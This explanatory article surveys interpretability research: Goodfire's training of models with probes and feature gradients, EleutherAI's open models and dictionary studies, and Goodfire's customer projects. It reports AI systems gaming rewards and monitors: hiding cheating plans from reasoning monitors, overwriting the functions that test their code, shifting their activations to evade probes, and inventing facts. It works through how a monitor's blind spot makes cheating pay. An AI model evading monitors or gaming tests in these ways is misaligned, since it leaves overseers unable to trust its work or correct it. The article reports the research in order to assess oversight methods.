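Transluce's assistants examine a model without changing it. In February 2026, Goodfire said it would also use interpretability to control what a model learns during training, an approach it calls *intentional design*. It soon published an experiment in which a model made 58% fewer false statements. Critics replied that such training could ruin the tools people need to check models.

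### Choosing what a model learns

Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out the idea in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or rewards and train again, hoping their tests catch everything that matters. McGrath wants to see what each training example would teach the model and keep only the wanted part. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had already written about "intentionally designed systems" before the company's Series B, in *On optimism for interpretability* (2025).

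McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it always talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient, which shows how training is pushing the activations, and compares it with each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

push on a feature = average over the text of [activation × (feature direction · gradient)]

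The dot stands for the overlap between the two directions. The result is a list of labelled features and how strongly the text affects each one. Some features, such as "encouraging and positive language", have little to do with arithmetic or pirates. If a user complains about the pirate talk, a developer could look for the pirate features on the list and keep the model from learning them.

Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because training on the texts still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's rule is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients), which means making the wanted lesson the easiest one to learn. He says algorithms exist that can do this for the pirate case, but in March Goodfire was still keeping much of its work on them unpublished. He also admits that current techniques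 can shape only fairly simple behaviour, and that the labels may go out of date as training changes the model.

### Rewarding good corrections

The experiment published in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and did not edit gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score attempts at a maths problem with little compute, but scoring factual claims takes a strong model with web search. The team therefore used such a model once, to label a set of examples, and then trained probes to predict the labels from activations.

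The experiment used Google's Gemma 3 12B and questions that called for long factual answers. In such an answer, Gemma might write that settlers founded Dallas in 1861, when the correct year is 1841.

1. One probe marks "1861" as a claim that someone could check.
2. A second probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false. On test data it had an AUROC of 0.94.
3. If the estimate is high, the software asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether it wants to keep, retract or correct the claim.
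4. A third probe scores retractions, such as "I'm not sure about the year", and a fourth scores corrections, such as "It was 1841".

The reward for Gemma's reply is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An unmodified copy of Gemma rates legibility and relevance. The third and fourth probes also read the activations of an unmodified copy as it processes the reply. The scores are multiplied, so scores of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 give a reward of 0.72, and gibberish that scores well on a probe still gets almost no reward.

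| Setup | Fall in false statements |
|---|---|
| Trained Gemma, no monitor | 10% |
| Original Gemma, monitor on, corrections inserted into the answer | About 31% |
| Trained Gemma, monitor on, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, monitor on, best of 32 corrections inserted | 58% |

For every 100 false statements the original Gemma model made, training alone removed 10. Inserting corrections into the answer prevented another 35, because Gemma stopped building on its mistakes and became more careful. The corrections resolved 13 more, leaving 42. In its funding announcement, Goodfire said it had used reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations "by half", but most of that fall depends on running the probes while the model is in use. With the probes running, the original Gemma gets more than half of the improvement without reinforcement learning.

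When Gemma wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim, choosing among them by probe score gave a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than the obvious cheap alternative, choosing by Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information that its ratings didn't reflect. Prasad and colleagues spent $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

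Gemma's other abilities changed little. The largest drop across ten benchmarks was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The mathematics result is weaker evidence of this, because the original model scored only 23% in the team's set-up, while Google reports 84%. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. It made about 7% fewer claims when corrections were inserted, and repeated corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent.

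### The objection

A probe only approximates what its makers want to measure, and training raises the probe's score in whatever way is easiest. The model may stop making false statements, but it may also learn to make the kinds the probe misses, or change its activations so that the probe no longer recognises them. The probe would then show nothing wrong, and a developer who trusted it would be worse off than one with no probe.

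OpenAI had seen something similar with the reasoning that models write before they answer. When researchers penalised a model for writing plans to cheat, it cheated less at first. Later the cheating came back, but the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gave such training its nickname.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A commenter on the post argued that activations might need special protection. If developers train on a model's behaviour, its written reasoning may still reveal a bad motive, and if they train on the reasoning, the activations may still reveal it. If they train on the activations too, they have no further evidence to check. The commenter also expected labs to adopt any useful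 method that nobody had shown to be harmful, and thought they should instead wait for evidence that it is safe.

The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* suggests that editing the gradient might avoid the problem, since it doesn't penalise the model for setting off a detector, but leaves open whether this makes a difference. One reply argued that it would help only if developers understood every part of the gradient, because otherwise the model would learn the unwanted lesson through the parts they didn't understand.

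### How Goodfire answers

McGrath agrees that the crudest version, which computes gradients through the probe, fails. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he called this an "extremely bad idea" because the gradients give the exact changes to the model's activations that would evade the probe. Goodfire's experiment had two protections. The model received only a score, and the probe read a frozen copy, so a shift in the model's own activations could not by itself raise the score. To get a high score dishonestly, the model would have had to produce text that made the frozen Gemma register a good correction when there was none.

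The second protection helps, but it makes the frozen copy much like any other judge that reads text, and a model can still learn to write replies that such a judge scores highly. The team checked for this by having Gemini, a stronger model with web search, grade the final replies. McGrath thinks it implausible that Gemma learned to fool both the probe and Gemini.

Prasad's team also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 replies, and the success rates were practically the same whether the activations came from the original Gemma or the trained one. The result comes from a single training run. McGrath added that when training went on too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe.

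A larger gap in this evidence is that the training rewarded good corrections but never punished Gemma for setting off the probe that detects false statements. The experiment therefore shows that two probes for grading corrections still worked after training, but not what happens to a lie detector when a model is punished for lying.

For more dangerous uses, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final test could use slower ones, such as activation oracles. He concedes that the tools may share assumptions, in which case training on one could make several unreliable. Activation oracles have also produced weak results so far, so it is doubtful that they would work well as a final test. In the interview, McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam said that nobody should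 yet use these techniques on a frontier model or to make a model less deceptive.

Goodfire has also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, an approach that doesn't reward the model for its score on a detector. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes open models, described this work in September 2026.

### Later experiments

FAR.AI published a study of the same question a few days after Goodfire's paper. According to McGrath, the study confirmed that computing gradients through a probe fails immediately, and found that a poor probe puts less training pressure on the model to change its behaviour.

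The most detailed outside test came in November. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on tasks with a loophole. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. When a probe detected this, the model lost some of its reward. Most of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The model first found cheats the probe had never been able to recognise, and later its activations shifted as well.

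The shift weakens the case for the first of Goodfire's two protections, because this model also received only a score. It doesn't test the second, because the probe ran on the model being trained rather than on a frozen copy.

The rewards show how little evasion it takes. The model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, and it could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. If the monitor catches a share d of the cheats, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and takes away 3 points each time, the average rewards are

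cheating = 0.5 + 3 − 3d

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

With d = 0.9, cheating earns 0.8, which is less than honesty earns. Cheating earns more once d falls below 0.75, so the model needs only a modest blind spot in the monitor. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors, which no model can learn to exploit. These simulated monitors worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

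A language model that judged the code by reading it could be fooled too. With this judge, the share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%. Using a judge that doesn't rely on activations therefore doesn't prevent the problem, though it does leave the activations available for someone else to check.

The shift in activations disappeared when the team dropped flagged answers from the training data without imposing a penalty. The model still learned cheats that the probe missed. Larger penalties suppressed more cheating but caused larger shifts, and at the harshest settings 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

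Another task, writing short biographies, is similar to Goodfire's. The reward depended on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so the model could score higher by inventing some. The probe caught 68% of such cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The improved version reduced the problem by just 9%, while a stronger language-model judge reduced it by 86%.

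Balsam had suggested in March that such a competing incentive might change Goodfire's result, and McGrath had called it a good experiment to run. Wong's team used a smaller model and no frozen copy, so the incentive may not be the whole explanation. But commercial training combines many rewards, some of which favour confident answers over true ones. Goodfire's experiment had no such conflict, and the obvious next test would be to repeat it with a competing incentive while keeping the frozen copy.

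### Companies, labs and secrecy

In February, a critic on LessWrong said Goodfire's whole value lay in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. The critic couldn't see how Goodfire's investors would profit unless the company helped labs train frontier models. In the same thread, *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath replied that labs would be "terrible customers" because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could soon do the work themselves. Nanda made similar points and doubted that a lab would pay even $25 million. He thought companies that adapt open models were a more likely market. According to Balsam, Goodfire's client contracts start at seven figures.

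McGrath promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, but he wouldn't rule out selling to the labs. He said Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or, one day, a training method that had proved safe. The critic thought a lab was more likely to buy the whole company. OpenAI did explore a purchase, but its leaders had spoken with Goodfire while staff were trying to explain security breaches caused by OpenAI's own AI, according to The Information. They may therefore have been more interested in diagnosis than in training.

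Labs also want better models, so they have the same reason to try this kind of training. Nanda has worked on it himself and says participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme have too. He doesn't expect labs to use it on frontier models soon, because changing their training systems would be a "massive pain". One commenter estimated that the change would take a few days. Another pointed out that labs have long used reward models, which are much like probes on a network's last layer, so the line between ordinary training and the forbidden kind is less clear than the nickname suggests.

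Anthropic has said it hopes to keep interpretability for testing, but that intention may not be enough, because a lab can weaken one of its own safety checks without meaning to and without selling anything. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) to the reward function. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

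Goodfire's legal form probably matters more for what outsiders can check. McGrath gave two reasons for not publishing some of the work on training: commercial interest, and the risk of publishing most of a method before discovering that it is dangerous. A nonprofit might share the second reason, but the first would apply to it much less. Wong, a MATS participant, released the code and all three tasks, so anyone can try to overturn the November results. Nobody outside Goodfire can test its unpublished ways of editing gradients like this. Balsam argues that Goodfire has a commercial reason to be careful, because it also sells monitors and would lose part of its business if its training made them useless. That incentive is a safeguard only if Goodfire or its customers can tell by other means that a monitor has stopped working.

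## Open models and repeat tests: EleutherAI

Outsiders can rerun much of EleutherAI's research, because the nonprofit publishes language models along with their training text, intermediate versions and software for studying them. Frontier labs have little reason to do the same, since training records help competitors and can lead to copyright claims. A university group may want to, but the students who write its software graduate, and often nobody maintains it afterwards.

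### Pythia and the growth of a circuit

EleutherAI released the Pythia models in April 2023. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each model processed about 300 billion tokens, and models trained on the same version of the Pile received the text in the same order.

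The team saved 154 checkpoints (intermediate versions) of each model: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps and one after every 1,000 steps. By comparison, some GPT-Neo models had only 30 checkpoints, some BLOOM models eight and some OPT models two. EleutherAI also provides a script that rebuilds the exact batch of text for any step. If a model learns to complete the Dallas sentence between steps 20,000 and 21,000, a researcher can search the two billion tokens it was trained on in that interval. A larger Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, so if it learned the answer sooner, data order can't be the reason.

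*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used the checkpoints to study how circuits form. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task's circuit consists of *attention heads*, parts of an attention layer that each move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

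At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much every connection in the model mattered to the answer. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with those from a sentence with the names swapped.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the models learned the task. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the overall procedure stayed the same. With eight evenly spaced checkpoints instead of 154, the first would have come at 37.5 billion tokens, and the researchers would have missed this head's time as a name mover.

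### Newer models with open training records

That study used simple tasks and only Pythia models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared a Pythia model with OLMo and OLMoE, two open models from Ai2. In all three, heads that continue a repeated pattern formed within roughly the first 2% of training. Individual heads changed roles here too, and only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both. But another behaviour, attending mainly to the first token of a text, spread gradually through Pythia's heads and suddenly through OLMo's. Timings from Pythia may therefore not hold for other model families.

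Pythia still has the best record of the very start of training. Its first checkpoint after training begins comes at 2 million tokens, compared with 2 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. But Ai2 trained its two models on ten to seventeen times as much text, which makes them more like current models. Ai2 has continued the series with Olmo 3, which the software developer Simon Willison says comes with its full training data, training process and checkpoints.

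EleutherAI often trains its newer models to answer narrower questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained models on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test to measure how much this inflates the models' scores. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, though they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

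The two Comma models are closer to Pythia in purpose. EleutherAI trained them on openly licensed and public-domain text and released the data and checkpoints. But both have 7 billion parameters, so researchers can't use them to compare models of different sizes.

Open models also let outsiders follow up on a lab's findings. Anthropic had shown that the middle layers of its closed models contain a set of directions that steer the output. In *J-space, open models*, Elie used open models to study when these directions form in training and whether they transfer between models. Anthropic's model Fable ran most of the experiments on its own. Elie isn't a specialist and warned that the experimental designs might not make sense to someone who is. The results therefore need checking, but the data are public.

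### Labelling millions of features

A large dictionary contains far more features than people could label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the work and released the software as a library called Delphi. It has three steps:

1. Delphi runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active.
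2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 short passages that activate the feature and writes a label.
3. A language model receives the label and new passages, and has to work out which ones activate the feature.

In *simulation*, the older way to do the third step, the model predicts how active the feature is at every token. Paulo's team proposed tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the model judges only whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the feature is active on marked words in the passage. The team compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels.

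| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Comparing numerical summaries of label and passage | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing was cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgement. Writing labels for a million features would cost about $200, by the team's estimate, while checking them all by detection would cost $5,880.

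The choice of passages also affected the labels. Labels based only on the strongest activations were precise but often failed on weaker ones, while labels based on a wider sample could be too vague. Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the output. One made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, much like the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied. For such features, the team changed the activation and tested whether a label described the resulting text.

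Working with Neuronpedia, EleutherAI published labels for several Gemma and Llama dictionaries. Boggust, Ren and colleagues later replaced free-form labels with a structured language in *Semantic Regexes* (2025). The structured labels were about as accurate but more concise and consistent. A clear feature can get a low score because its label is bad, so EleutherAI has since developed tests that don't need labels.

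### The same data, different features

A sparse autoencoder begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. If its features are the language model's real units, changing the seed shouldn't change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

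The feature for "Texas" could be number 12 in one dictionary and number 9,001 in the other, so the researchers first had to match them. They used an algorithm that pairs features one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for rebuilding the activations, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once using each kind of direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

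The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features, and for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, they shared 30%. The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with larger dictionaries. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words.

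Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their result rules out the idea that one training run finds all the model's real features. Each run might find a different part of a larger set of real features, or the runs might divide the same activations in different, equally good ways.

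If the runs were sampling from a limited set of features, almost every feature should eventually appear in more than one dictionary as runs are added. With nine runs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This makes a small set of real features unlikely, though nine runs can't show what would happen with hundreds.

For safety work, the finding matters most when researchers look for something and don't find it. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, another seed might have produced one. Swapping Texas for California is less vulnerable to this problem because it directly tests what particular features do.

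The study also exposed a weakness in another team's research, which had used the same kind of matching to align features from neighbouring layers in DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every dictionary, so some of the matches probably came from the shared seed.

### How other researchers answered

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that dictionaries can be much more consistent and that researchers should routinely measure their consistency. They reached about 0.80 on a language model's activations. This figure is the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42%. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the threshold of 0.7.

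Song's team also proved that two dictionaries must agree if, among other conditions, they rebuild the activations perfectly and the data is sufficiently varied. Real dictionaries don't rebuild activations perfectly, and real data may not be varied enough. If every text about Texas also mentioned oil, an autoencoder would have no basis for separating the two. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, no method based only on rebuilding can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

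The most detailed answer came from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) at the company T-Tech. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to superficial details such as fragments of words.

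The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. This supports the view that, at least for these features, the runs divide the same activations in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that this explains every case. More training helped only up to a point, with about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

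The same team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Labels for the resulting features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared with another seed. A high score from a tool like Delphi is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

Accurately rebuilding a model's activations is also weak evidence for claims about particular features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used EleutherAI's matching method to compare dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features matched closely. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A claim about a particular feature is much stronger if the feature reappears with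 other seeds and has the expected effect when researchers change it.

EleutherAI has published other discouraging results about methods it helps to develop. In one study, strengthening the features involved in refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but worse at unrelated, harmless tasks. In another, none of the detectors for unusual internal activity worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI gives its tools away, so it has less to lose from such findings than a company that sells its tools.

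### From features to training data

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025), from late 2025, describes a way to automate part of the slow work of interpreting a circuit diagram. EleutherAI's Gonçalo Paulo, who had co-written the seed study, supervised the work.

EleutherAI also works on *data attribution*, which traces a model's behaviour to the texts it learned from. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free library with several methods for this. The most accurate, MAGIC, works backwards through an entire training run to calculate how each text affected a later answer. Methods that need less computation use only one or a few checkpoints. To compare the methods, the team trained GPT-2 again 400 times on different selections of text and measured how well each method had predicted the results.

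| Method | What it examines | Correlation with actual results |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The large gap shows why open training records matter. For models without them, such as Llama and Qwen, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on further training they do themselves.

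Quirke and colleagues trained one of the Deep Ignorance models on biosecurity texts, used MAGIC to score every token, and then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that had helped most. The model's loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Developers could use such scores to filter dangerous knowledge more precisely.

Jaburi and others had already used Bergson to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Removing the texts that Bergson identified reduced the problem at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text. Goodfire works on the same problem with Ai2, but anyone can download EleutherAI's software and try it on another model.

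### What usage counts measure

PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, lists six of EleutherAI's interpretability packages, including Delphi, Bergson and Sparsify, which trains sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI's interpretability software is less popular than its Evaluation Harness, a general tool for testing language models. In early 2026, about 11,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the Evaluation Harness, and about 2,800 had bookmarked Pythia. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

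Several papers show how researchers use EleutherAI's releases. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used EleutherAI's method to label and score 540 features for about $50. *Hidden Holes* (2024), on the geometry of language models' activations, used Pythia's checkpoints to follow changes during training. Ghosh's team, with members at IBM and two universities, used both a Pythia model and the matching method.

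A citation alone shows less, because researchers may cite software because they ran it or only because it is related to their own. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for tracing circuits, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) both cite Sparsify. Song's team cited the seed study partly to dispute its pessimism.

Use is also an imperfect measure of influence. The researchers who labelled 540 features could probably have managed with other software, so their use of EleutherAI's method is weak evidence of its influence. Gerasimov's team ran its main experiments on GPT-2 instead of Pythia, but it was answering a question that Paulo and Belrose had raised, and download counts would not reflect that influence.

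The best evidence of influence is a study that would have been impossible without the release. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because no other model family offered checkpoints for so many sizes, and they left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. Two of the four authors worked at EleutherAI, though, so outside studies such as *Hidden Holes* are better evidence that researchers elsewhere needed the models. Use inside frontier labs is much harder to trace, because labs can save checkpoints of their own models and don't have to disclose which outside tools they use.

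## What Goodfire's customers and partners report

Unlike EleutherAI, Goodfire sells its work, and paying customers have more reason to check the results. Three projects have detailed public accounts: a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease, a search for flaws in Ai2's training data, and a privacy filter at the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Some results are promising, but interpretability did not clearly outperform the best method that doesn't use it in any of the three projects.

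### From Ember to Silico

On 23 December 2024 Goodfire released Ember, an interface that programmers called from their own code. Goodfire ran two Llama models on its servers, each with a sparse autoencoder. A customer could adjust features by hand, or describe the desired behaviour and let the software choose the features. The software could also react to what the model was doing, for example by turning up the refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak. Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and the AI-testing startup Haize Labs as early users.

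By April 2025, Goodfire was using the name Ember for a general platform that worked with many kinds of model, and described the Llama interface as an early application. In 2026 it launched Silico, an AI agent that had begun as an internal tool. According to AI Engineer's *Goodfire*, a user gives Silico a research goal, and the agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results the user can inspect. It can train probes and sparse autoencoders and trace a model's behaviour to its training data.

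Goodfire charges companies $1,000 a month for each Silico user, while projects staffed by its own researchers cost seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire also planned lower prices and grants for safety researchers.

### What the money buys

Many of the basic tools are free. Goodfire released Ember's sparse autoencoders in January 2025, and Neuronpedia hosts the larger one. *NNsight and NDIF* presents a free library and shared servers for experiments on open-weight models too big for a researcher's own computers. Goodfire's customers pay mainly for help with their private models from people, or now an agent, able to choose useful experiments. They also get an audited security certificate, which a company may require before giving anyone access to an unreleased model.

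Customers also pay Goodfire for engineering. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, explains how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, to train a sparse autoencoder. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken almost a year.

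Software for running large models is much faster, but its makers designed it to return answers, not activations. It joins words from unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into pieces and spreads the model over eight chips. Goodfire modified one such program in three steps:

1. The program copies the activations into spare memory on the chip, so the model doesn't have to wait.
2. A separate process moves them to the computer's ordinary memory.
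3. Another process sorts them by text and position and writes them to disk.

One machine with eight chips then handled 14,000 tokens per second. With ten machines, the whole job takes

3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same machines. The compressed activations filled 33 terabytes. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on them and used the features to change the model's written reasoning while it was still reasoning.

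Few university groups could afford this. But speed isn't evidence that the features are accurate, and Goodfire gave examples of the steering instead of measuring it on a benchmark. Transluce reached the same scale with activation oracles six months later, so a customer doesn't necessarily need a venture-funded company for such work.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The neuroscience company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model of human DNA and methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. It then used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. It trained the classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know which of thousands of possible signals it relied on, and testing them all in the laboratory would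 have taken too long.

Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team to find out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and used gradients to trace the diagnosis back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were closely related to DNA fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

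They then built a much simpler classifier that didn't need Pleiades. They measured fragment length seven ways in each of 354 DNA regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measures that were useful in at least 90 of the resamples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports how this classifier and three others did on 25 new people from a different study.

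| Measures used | AUROC on new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Testing on people from another study is good practice, but 25 people is a very small sample. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length may be no better than methylation. Halving the width of an interval would take about 100 people, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how the studies collected their data rather than the disease.

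Comparing the biomarker with the methylation and cell-type classifiers tests how well it performs, but not how much interpretability contributed to finding it. A proper baseline for that would be a statistician with the same blood data and no access to Pleiades. Someone who knew the cancer research might have tried fragment length anyway. Goodfire makes the more modest claim that looking inside the model helped the team decide what to test first. That is plausible, though nobody measured how much time it saved.

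Goodfire and Prima Mente produced all these results themselves. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the version for prospective customers, says that laboratory validation was under way and that a publication would follow. Neither account reports that an outside group has replicated the results.

Goodfire's work on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has had more outside scrutiny, since *Nature* published it. The team found features that match known biology, such as the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Biologists had already mapped many of these, so the features could be checked against known answers. The match is evidence that Evo 2 learned real biology, but not that interpretability can discover anything new. With the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire has since used Evo 2 to predict the effects of 4.2 million genetic variants and suggest explanations.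 The results are free to use, but AI Engineer stresses that they aren't diagnoses.

### Finding the flaws in Ai2's data

The second case uses data that Ai2 published. One of the last stages in training Ai2's Olmo 3 models uses Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and training makes the model favour answers like the preferred one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what the pairs would teach a model before anyone trained on them. The paper came out in June, and Ai2 published its own account of the work in September.

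The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, ran both answers in each pair through a model that had not yet had this training. They grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder and compared how often each group was active. In simplified form,

signal = activity in preferred answers − activity in rejected answers

If a group of refusal features has a negative signal, training should make the model refuse less. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). A version that looked at particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

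The 90% figure may not hold for what users would notice on new prompts, because the same autoencoder supplied the predictions and measured the outcome, and the prompts came from Dolci itself. The finding that training on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests is more convincing, because the team confirmed it on public benchmarks. The researchers traced part of this effect to pairs in which the preferred answer accepted a fictional excuse, such as playing a rogue AI that needs to find a drug dealer, while the rejected answer refused.

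They also found a group of pairs that rewarded vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed this, because nobody would think to write a test for it.

Fixing the problems was harder. The most successful method changed the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and reversing the sign rewards a feature instead. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse harmless ones. The team had less success with four narrower behaviours, including flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions. Its best fixes reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented web links was statistically reliable. The models still invented some links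 after that fix.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test on a flaw the researchers planted themselves. They added talk of goblins to 5% of the training examples, and the model then brought up goblins in about half its answers. Several of their methods removed most of the goblin talk. The paper presents this as proof that the approach can both find and fix a flaw, but the experiment tested the fix much more than the search, because the team built its goblin detector from separate examples made for the purpose.

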